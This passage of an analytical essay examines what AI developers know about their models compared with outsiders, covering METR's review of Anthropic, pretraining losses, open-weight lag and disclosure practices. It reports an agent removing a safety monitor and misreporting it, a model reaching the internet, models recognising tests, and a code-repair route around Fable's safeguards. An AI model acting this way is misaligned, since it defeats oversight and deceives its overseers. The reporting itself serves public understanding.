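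Careful outside readers knew much less. Anthropic's August risk report mentioned Model 2, but thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, could only guess that the company might be keeping it back because it was specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release. Anthropic's report covered events up to 15 July, too early to assess the other two.

Sometimes a model's result is published before the model is released. In October the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a faster method for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The method overturned a standard assumption about how hard the problem is, and an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof. Other researchers could infer that an unreleased model was capable of work at this level, but not how often it failed or what else it could do.

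### How much the private scores changed

METR used the private scores to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. It estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its estimate was higher because it included models not yet released.

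In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi thinks that outsiders looking only at public models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Mythos. That may be right, but the private scores moved the estimate by only 0.2. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. On this question, METR's choice of method mattered more than its access to the secret models.

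The private evidence about what caused the speed-up may have been more useful. METR guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using AI in its research, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish as accepting that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

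But METR reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to put it together. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because employees can feel 12 times as productive without the company working 12 times as fast.

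### What a company learns by using its own models

Companies can also learn things that benchmarks miss by watching their models do real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

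*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher estimate for the best public models. On METR's tasks with checkable answers, these models could succeed about half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. The two figures come from different tasks and scoring methods, so they don't contradict each other. Much of the gap is probably because METR's tasks are self-contained, while research inside a company depends on other people's code, unclear goals and half-finished experiments.

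Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data of this kind to argue that forecasters have overestimated what AI can do in practice, and complains that Anthropic has published less of them than OpenAI. The data do give companies knowledge that outsiders lack. But they describe how useful a model is to people who want it to succeed at machine-learning research, and a company has no similar record of people trying to make a pathogen.

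### Computing power and training scores

Outsiders usually estimate a model's training computation by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the share of their theoretical speed that the developer achieved. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If the chips ran at a third of that speed for 95 days:

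25,000 × 3.1 × 10¹⁴ × 8.2 million seconds × 1/3 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

At half speed, the answer would be about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Without a leak, outsiders also have to guess the number of chips and the length of the run. In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high, and that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. Anthropic had always known the real figures, while outsiders who judged the models' abilities from their estimated size were typically relying on numbers that were too high.

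Companies have also kept their pretraining losses secret. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, and the loss measures how badly it does. But in November OpenAI published its losses going back to GPT-3.5. It measured them on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

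At each step the model gives some probability, *p*, to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, so raising *e* to the power of minus the loss gives the probability the model typically assigned to the right token:

GPT-3.5: e^−0.99 ≈ 37%

GPT-4: e^−0.91 ≈ 40%

The model that began solving open mathematical problems: e^−0.76 ≈ 47%

METR calculated from these figures that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to AI doing the research. OpenAI's staff could watch this for months before anyone else.

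The figure of seven may be too high. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, when it introduced GPT-4o. If the new one cuts text into longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, so progress before 2026 could look slower than it was. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

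Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December with loss figures for Claude and a comparison that limits what anyone can conclude from them. The figures below, for OpenAI's models, come from ITHome's Chinese-language report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
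| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 is much more capable because OpenAI trained it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but ranks only third in ability. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and had seen this as a disaster. If he is right, GPT-4.5's ability surprised OpenAI even though the company knew exactly how much computing power it had used to train the model.

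### Incidents

A company may learn that its model has misbehaved long before the public does, or may be the only one to find out. In the week of Xu's remarks, OpenAI promised to regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised model behaviour, according to The Standard. On 20 September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed the work on 1 October. Later that month, it disclosed that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from some code and given a false account of what it had done, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

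OpenAI's promise narrows the gap in knowledge between the company and everyone else, but only for incidents that OpenAI notices and chooses to describe. The incidents are also evidence that the company did not fully know what its models could do, since it would presumably have stopped a model from reaching the internet if it had expected this.

### Abilities that developers did not plan

Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview to specialise in hacking. Kaplan told Fischer (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s New AI Model?*, that its skill at finding and exploiting flaws was a by-product of general intelligence and ability with software. Anthropic's testing found the skill in time for the company to restrict the model. But the company could test for hacking because people already knew hacking was a danger and had built benchmarks for it.

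Pachocki does not assume this will be true next time. He expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, which would mean that a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 50%. "I don't know what those capabilities will be," he writes, and OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He can infer from the loss that new abilities are probably coming, but not whether they will matter most to chemists, hackers or mathematicians.

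The table of losses gives another reason to doubt that companies know what their models can do, since a finished model may have more potential than its developer has drawn out. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and further training later produced much stronger models, including o3, at almost the same loss. Reinforcement learning probably taught these models new skills as well as bringing out old ones, so nobody can say how much of o3's ability was already in GPT-4o. OpenAI could not have worked this out from GPT-4o's loss at release.

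### Tests the models recognise

Developers have much better access to their models than outsiders do, but they face the same problem when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. In November, researchers at METR had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. METR's *Notes* reports that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. The models often notice that a setting looks fake or that a task is designed to tempt them into misbehaving.

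Anthropic's larger recent models did better on its automated measure of misalignment, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Kaplan warned that the models' growing awareness of being tested makes such results harder to interpret. The larger models may behave better, or they may be better at recognising when they are being tested. Anthropic can look for signs of this recognition in a model's internal activity, which customers can't do, though not yet very reliably.

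### Tests that stop working

Even when a model performs at its best, it can be too capable for a test to measure well. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, from a mixture of tasks it can do and tasks it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of five to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had too few tasks that the model failed. David Rein of METR warned readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

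METR has since added longer tasks. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues also includes tasks that are hard to score, because research depends on judgement as well as working code. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When a computer cannot check an answer, a person has to read it, and experts may disagree about how good it is.

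Tests with automatic scoring can also overstate what a model can do. In March, METR found that maintainers of several software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic checks. A company that relied on the benchmark would have thought its model was about twice as useful for that work as it actually was.

### What outsiders caught

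Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Claude Fable 5's safeguards that led the US government to block the model in June. thezvi explains in *AI #173* how an attacker could have used it. Fable would refuse an instruction to hack a server, but a user could ask it to repair some code, work out from the repairs where the security holes had been, and attack systems still running the old version.

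In thezvi's view, Anthropic could not remove the weakness without making the model worse at programming, since a model that writes secure code has to recognise insecure code. I think this convincingly explains why the problem is hard to fix, but it also suggests that Anthropic could have foreseen the problem. Anthropic already knew that Fable could find flaws, but had missed a gap in its safeguards.

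METR's work at Anthropic is a more instructive case because METR used the company's own figures and interpreted them differently. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years' progress in one. It plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

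According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

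Anthropic's staff had already considered this possibility, but METR showed that the public statement expressed more confidence than the evidence supported. METR could do this only because Anthropic had invited it in and shared the private report.

### Does more computing power bring more knowledge?

More computing power lets a company test more. OpenAI reports that the tenth of its researchers who used AI most each used at least $23,000 worth a day in October, at the prices it charges customers. AISI's simulated break-in cost about $85 a run with Claude Opus 4.5, so one such researcher's daily use would pay for about 270 runs. AISI usually ran each model ten times. A company can therefore find rare successes that an outside tester would miss, and it can fine-tune a copy of the model for every danger it has thought of.

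But testers also need suitable tasks, and they need to time people doing them. METR estimates that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase in a year. If that continued, the 27-hour tasks of November 2026 would become 270-hour tasks a year later, each taking nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Timing one skilled person on each of 50 such tasks would take 13,500 hours, or almost seven years of full-time work. Companies can hire more people and accept rougher estimates, but more chips would not replace this work. AI might one day design the tests, though METR's staff found none of the evaluations that current models produced useful.

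The same computing power also helps build the next model, which the company then has to study. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* observes that developers often learn what a new model can do only after they have built it. If training advances faster than testing, a company can know less about each new model even while it learns more about its old ones.

### How large the advantage is

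Only the company itself knows which unreleased models it has, how much computation went into them and what has gone wrong internally, unless it tells someone. Anthropic, for example, is an outsider to OpenAI's unreleased models. Microsoft's AI chief has objected that different companies' losses are not directly comparable, so publishing them would not fully settle who is ahead.

For abilities that benchmarks can measure, companies' advantage over outsiders lasts a matter of months. When METR finished its work at Anthropic in late October, Model 2 was already at least three months old and still better than anything the public had used. At the rate of improvement METR has measured, a lead of three or four months roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. This substantial advantage can recur with each new model, but outsiders can measure much of the difference once the company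 releases the model or a rival matches it.

The companies' advantage is smallest for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. They can remove a model's refusals, read its training data and run a test thousands of times, but they first need to know what to look for. Chinese developers who read Pachocki's figures know that OpenAI's next model predicts text better than its last one, and they know about as much as he does about what new dangers it will bring.

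## How much do open models tell outsiders about the closed frontier?

People who cannot study a closed model directly can wait until an open-weight model reaches about the same level and test that one. In April 2026 only Anthropic and the organisations it had chosen could study a model that built complete attacks on software by itself. In August Z.AI released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could do the same, so anyone with enough computing power could study one. Kumari describes an experiment that a small research group could afford to repeat. Anthropic's researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and it combined them into an attack. Building the attack took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.AI's prices.

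The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. It is also how long outsiders wait before they can study an ability themselves instead of reading a company's account of it. Estimates for 2026 range from about two months to about ten, and much of the disagreement comes from how people measure it.

### Counting the days

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by counting back from the day its weights were published to the day a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index of general ability. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score on 1 September. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175.

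The lag then grows by a day every day until somebody publishes better weights, so a model's lag is smallest on the day it is released. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model but had fallen 93 days behind.

Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three months for 2023 to October 2025.

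"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch resampled its benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch had required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would have been six months. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April, just below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November, so it had caught up under Epoch's rule but not under the stricter one.

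### One model, two to eight months behind

DeepSeek released V4-Pro on 24 April 2026, and several evaluators measured how far it was behind the closed frontier. DeepSeek published its own benchmark results. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used a public index of general ability. AISI tested the model on hacking, and CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

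| Who measured | Tests | Closed model that V4-Pro matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks it selected | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | General index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated company network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks, two of them held out from the public | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

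The choice of tasks explains much of this. In CAISI's tests, V4-Pro scored 90% on graduate-level science questions, against 91% for Opus 4.6, and beat it on a mathematics contest. But V4-Pro scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, and 46% to its 63% on a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen. CAISI had committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them to make the model look bad.

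Open-weight models generally do worse on tests their developers could not see. *How far behind are open models?* puts them four to six months behind closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Epoch thinks a plausible reason is that open-weight developers work harder to raise their public scores. Private tests are probably the better guide to dangerous capabilities, since an attacker needs a model that can handle a target it has not practised on.

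A model's overall score also depends on how testers combine the results. CAISI gives each of its five subjects equal weight, so V4-Pro's good results in science and mathematics could not make up for the rest. V4-Pro scored 800 on CAISI's combined scale, while GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released one day earlier, scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high. If V4-Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

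CAISI's eight-month gap is also between countries, separating the best released American models from the best released Chinese ones. It measures the effect of openness only if the best Chinese model is also the best open-weight model in the world. Treating the gap between countries as the gap between open and closed models would be misleading, because by Raschka's figures the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one.

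CAISI (2025) reported scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, but did not estimate how far it lagged behind the closed frontier, and the scores are consistent with more than one estimate. The model got 93.1% on one mathematics contest, slightly ahead of GPT-5, which was three months old. On both hacking benchmarks it did worse than Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months old.

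Indexes change over time as well. In July, a day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that K3 had the third-highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By late November its stronger successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on that index against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In between, American companies had released much better models, but Artificial Analysis had also switched to new tests, on which the Chinese models did slightly worse. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* instead divides the years into eras and compares models on the benchmarks that defined the frontier in each era.

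### The lag in hacking

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. The two figures come from different kinds of test, so the range is not a margin of error. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier at all four difficulty levels, from novice to expert. The seven-month figure comes from tests on simulated networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

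AISI's internal tests had put the lag at six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so it concluded that the gap had narrowed. It warned, however, that open-weight models might not repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 soon came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks on Chrome, but Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it was further behind across a wider set of hacking benchmarks.

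AISI calls the lag between closed and open models "preparation time" for network defenders, because those with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers have similar tools. Researchers without that access rely on other people's reports during those months.

Once an open-weight model is released, outsiders can at least study it more cheaply than a closed one. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, the closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the open-weight V4-Pro cost 28 cents, at the developers' own prices. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, a group could make more than 40 with V4-Pro, which makes rare successes and failures much easier to see.

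### What six months amounts to

How much a lag matters depends on how fast the frontier is moving. At the rate METR measured, the length of task the best public models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. Over a lag of six months, that gives:

6 / 3.6 ≈ 1.67 doublings

2^1.67 ≈ 3.2

The closed models can therefore do tasks about 3.2 times as long as those an open-weight model six months behind can do. If the best closed model can do tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, the open one can do tasks that take about eight and a half. Outsiders who study the open model can see how AI handles a day's work, while the company can already see how it handles more than three days' work.

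For a given lag, the gap in capability between open and closed models is smaller if progress is slower. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which had ten security professionals help calibrate 291 hacking tasks. The study found that the length of hacking task models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were also 5.7 months behind, so they could do tasks half as long as closed models could.

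A shorter lag does not always mean a smaller difference in ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI put the doubling time for hacking at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. At the midpoints of AISI's lag estimates, eight months for 2025 and 5.5 for 2026, the closed models' lead grows from a factor of 2 to about 2.25. This comparison is rough because the lags and the doubling times come from different tests, but it suggests that faster progress at the frontier offset most or all of the reduction in the lag.

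Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, is more optimistic. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla used METR's data to 1 September to estimate that open models lag by 4.4 months. Mozilla also estimated that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR later put the frontier's doubling time at 3.6 months, which is shorter than Mozilla's figure for open models. At that rate, open models would slowly fall further behind.

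By late November, Tom's Hardware expected the Chinese models' lag to grow to as much as nine months because the United States had tightened chip controls and American companies had made their models harder to copy. At METR's rate, a nine-month lag would be a factor of nearly six.

Most of these figures also assume that the tester rents the open model from a company with enough hardware to run it. Mozilla found that the best open model overall scored ten points higher on the general index than the best one that fits on a single server, and 23 points higher than the best one that fits on a single graphics processor. People who want to retrain a model on their own machines therefore have to wait longer than the headline lag.

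### Where the comparison fails

An open-weight model can match a closed one overall and still differ from it in the skill that matters. In CAISI's figures, Kimi K2 Thinking beat another open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, on seven of eight benchmarks, often by a wide margin, but scored 40.0% to gpt-oss's 49.5% on the hacking benchmark Cybench. Anyone using K2 Thinking to estimate how well models of its general level could hack would have guessed too low. Similarly, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on a general index in the same month that it failed to take over its target in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks.

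Distillation, training a model on another's outputs, could make such differences more common. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese companies advanced this way, which several of them deny. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so far behind at building attacks. This is plausible because a closed model's filters block many hacking requests, so its public answers contain few complete attacks for another model to copy. If so, outsiders would learn most from a distilled open model about abilities they could already see through the closed model's API, and least about those behind its filters.

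All of the lags above compare open models with released closed ones. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and for K3.1 Pro there is some evidence of how much earlier. K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 in November. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 dates from July and was still ahead of every public model in late October, so it was presumably already better than Fable 5.1. If so, Anthropic had reached K3.1 Pro's level at least 96 days before Moonshot published the weights, compared with 64 days in Raschka's count.

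Some behaviour also depends on how a particular company trained its model. Outsiders can use GLM-5.3 to study how a model of its ability builds an attack, but they won't learn from it why Mythos 5 targeted real people during AISI's tests. Even if an open model did something similar, the reason might be different.

Waiting for open-weight models to catch up works worst for new dangers, because outsiders cannot find a danger in a model that is not yet capable of it. In early December, US security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, and eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. While the details were still unclear, thezvi concluded in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities people had not considered in advance, and that some would have terrifying consequences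 if closed American models did not have a large lead. A long lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to replace the encryption, but during those months most independent researchers cannot check how serious the danger is.

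## What do open and closed developers disclose about risk?

Until an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, independent researchers depend on what the closed model's developer writes about it. They often depend on developers' documents for open-weight models too, because hardly anyone can afford to retrain a model the size of Kimi K3. Publishing weights and writing candidly about risk are separate choices, and several companies do one and neglect the other.

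### Transparency scores

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled an index of AI companies' openness about their work since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had disclosed the size of its training data or named the outsiders who tested its model for risks. Each adequate disclosure earned one point. Publishing the weights was also worth only one point, so the score mostly reflects what a company has written down.

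The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 41, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had also made the test harder and kept only nine of the old questions unchanged. The five companies with open weights averaged 50 and the eight closed ones averaged 35, which seems to support Xu. But IBM, an open company, scored 95 and raised the open average. The median score was 32 for open companies, held by DeepSeek, and 37 for closed ones. Alibaba, the only other Chinese company in the index, scored 26, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The nine American companies averaged 43, or 36.5 without IBM.

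The table shows the share of points that six companies earned in some of the index's categories.

| Category | DeepSeek (open) | Alibaba (open) | Meta (open) | Anthropic (closed) | Google (closed) | OpenAI (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Computing power | 44% | 11% | 22% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Risks | 20% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
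| Safeguards in the model | 20% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 0% | 29% | 57% | 43% | 71% |

These open developers disclosed more about how they built their models, and the closed ones generally disclosed more about risks. Anyone who downloads a model can see its size and architecture, so a developer that releases the weights reveals little more by describing those details. Any company has a reason not to describe risks, because, as Wan and colleagues point out, doing so could help customers sue.

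Meta's scores are much like DeepSeek's, so the pattern is not limited to Chinese companies. Companies that publish weights can also disclose risks well. IBM got full marks in that category, while xAI, whose model was closed, got none. The categories are also small, so OpenAI's 60% on risks and DeepSeek's 20% represent three adequate disclosures and one.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four published results from pre-release risk tests alongside the model: the open developers IBM and AI21 Labs, and the closed developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Only IBM released enough for others to repeat the risk tests.

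The index covers the leading models of May 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, so it does not cover what companies disclose about their models now. Its scores also partly reflect the effort companies put into reporting, since those that filled in their own reports scored considerably higher. Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not fill in reports, so the researchers had to search for their disclosures. Z.AI, then called Zhipu, did not answer the invitation to take part.

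More recent evidence suggests that open-weight developers are not becoming more forthcoming about how they make their models. In *What Carries Forward?* (2026), Islam and Zaman checked the documents for 41 releases against 24 of the index's questions, all about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.2 points out of 24, while the other 14, which also came with substantial training code and data, averaged 16.1. None of the 27 broke down its data by subject, so nobody could tell from the documents how much biology or hacking material the data contained.

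DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six successive releases. The scoring was strict, counting an earlier document only if the developer had confirmed that it still applied to the new model. Even so, DeepSeek has disclosed less about what went into its newest model than it did in its early papers.

### Safety frameworks and test results

A safety framework is a company's public statement of the dangers it tests for, the results that would worry it and what it would then do. A system card, or model card, is the document a developer releases with a particular model, often including the results of such tests. Outsiders can compare the card with the framework to judge whether the company followed its own rules.

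Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June. The institute works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so its standards are demanding, and no company scored above C+ overall. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks, while DeepSeek, Z.AI, Alibaba and the French company Mistral had not. The table gives the grades for risk assessment, with examples of what each company has published about its models' dangerous abilities.

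| Company | Framework by June 2026 | Risk assessment | Published on dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | Hacking scores for Mythos 5; a company risk report |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | Safety tests for some major launches; worst-case tests of gpt-oss |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C+ | Safety tests for some major launches |
| Z.AI | No | F | Hacking scores for GLM-5.3 |
| Alibaba | No | F | A summary of its internal review of Qwen4-Max |
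| DeepSeek | No | F | Jailbreak results in its technical papers |
| Moonshot | Not graded | Not graded | Hacking scores for K3.1 Pro, with and without filtered training data |

Z.AI's entry is partly out of date, because the company has since written a risk management framework with Concordia AI. Moonshot also disclosed more about K3.1 Pro in October than it had about K3 in July. Both companies disclosed the most about hacking and much less about biology.

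The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results by the day of launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis did not count American releases in the same way, so these figures are of little use for comparing China with the United States. The total works out to about 95 models per company, so many must have been small or minor versions that no developer would test thoroughly.

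SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model together with published tests for hacking, biological and loss-of-control risks, though some may have run such tests privately. This matches what CAISI found with GLM-5.2 and Yong and colleagues found with Kimi K2.5. In both cases, outsiders ran the first public tests of this kind.

In December 2025, the American Security Project's *ASP AI Imperative 2030 Report Reveals Divide Between US and China* described a similar gap. Around 80% of the 15 leading US companies it examined published something about new risks, while none of the 15 largest Chinese companies by stock market value published an equivalent report. Choosing companies by market value leaves out private ones such as DeepSeek, a serious omission in a study of AI.

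DeepSeek has reported in its technical papers that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* DeepSeek said that a separate risk-control system dealt with the problem, but that system does not come with the weights.

American companies are ahead on paper in disclosing risk, but their documents have been late, incomplete or subject to change. Stanford (2025) noted that Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 significantly late and that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger limit. Outsiders can learn from a company's framework what it has promised,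 but they have to check later whether the promise still stands.

### Are Chinese models largely open?

When Xu spoke in September, he was right about most of the leading Chinese developers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max all had public weights, though K3 and GLM-5.3 were closed for their first week or two. Baidu, which had long kept its models closed, had begun releasing the weights of some leading ones, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

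On 16 November, two months after Xu's remark, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) reported that the widely used ranking site Arena had provisionally placed it first among Chinese models. Alibaba has promised smaller open-weight Qwen4 models, but the announcement gave no sizes, licence or date, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*.

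Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Alibaba had earlier offered its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model only through an API, then went back to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8. Webster thinks the most likely explanation is commercial. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it has the computers to serve customers and a reason to attract them, whereas Chinese start-ups struggle to serve demand and train their next models with the chips they have. Releasing weights gets a start-up's model used on other people's computers.

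If that is right, Chinese companies release open models partly because they are short of computing power. Those that get more, as Xu hopes they will, may have less reason to publish their best models. They could instead do what OpenAI does and sell a strong closed model while giving away a weaker open one.

Chinese state media often claim that most of the world's high-performance open models come from China, as in Xinhua's *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026). The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025* supports this claim, reporting that 22 releases from five Chinese labs outranked the best open American model on a popular leaderboard. But China could produce most of the world's good open models while keeping its best model closed. Outsiders who wanted to test it would then be in the same position as those who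 want to test Claude.

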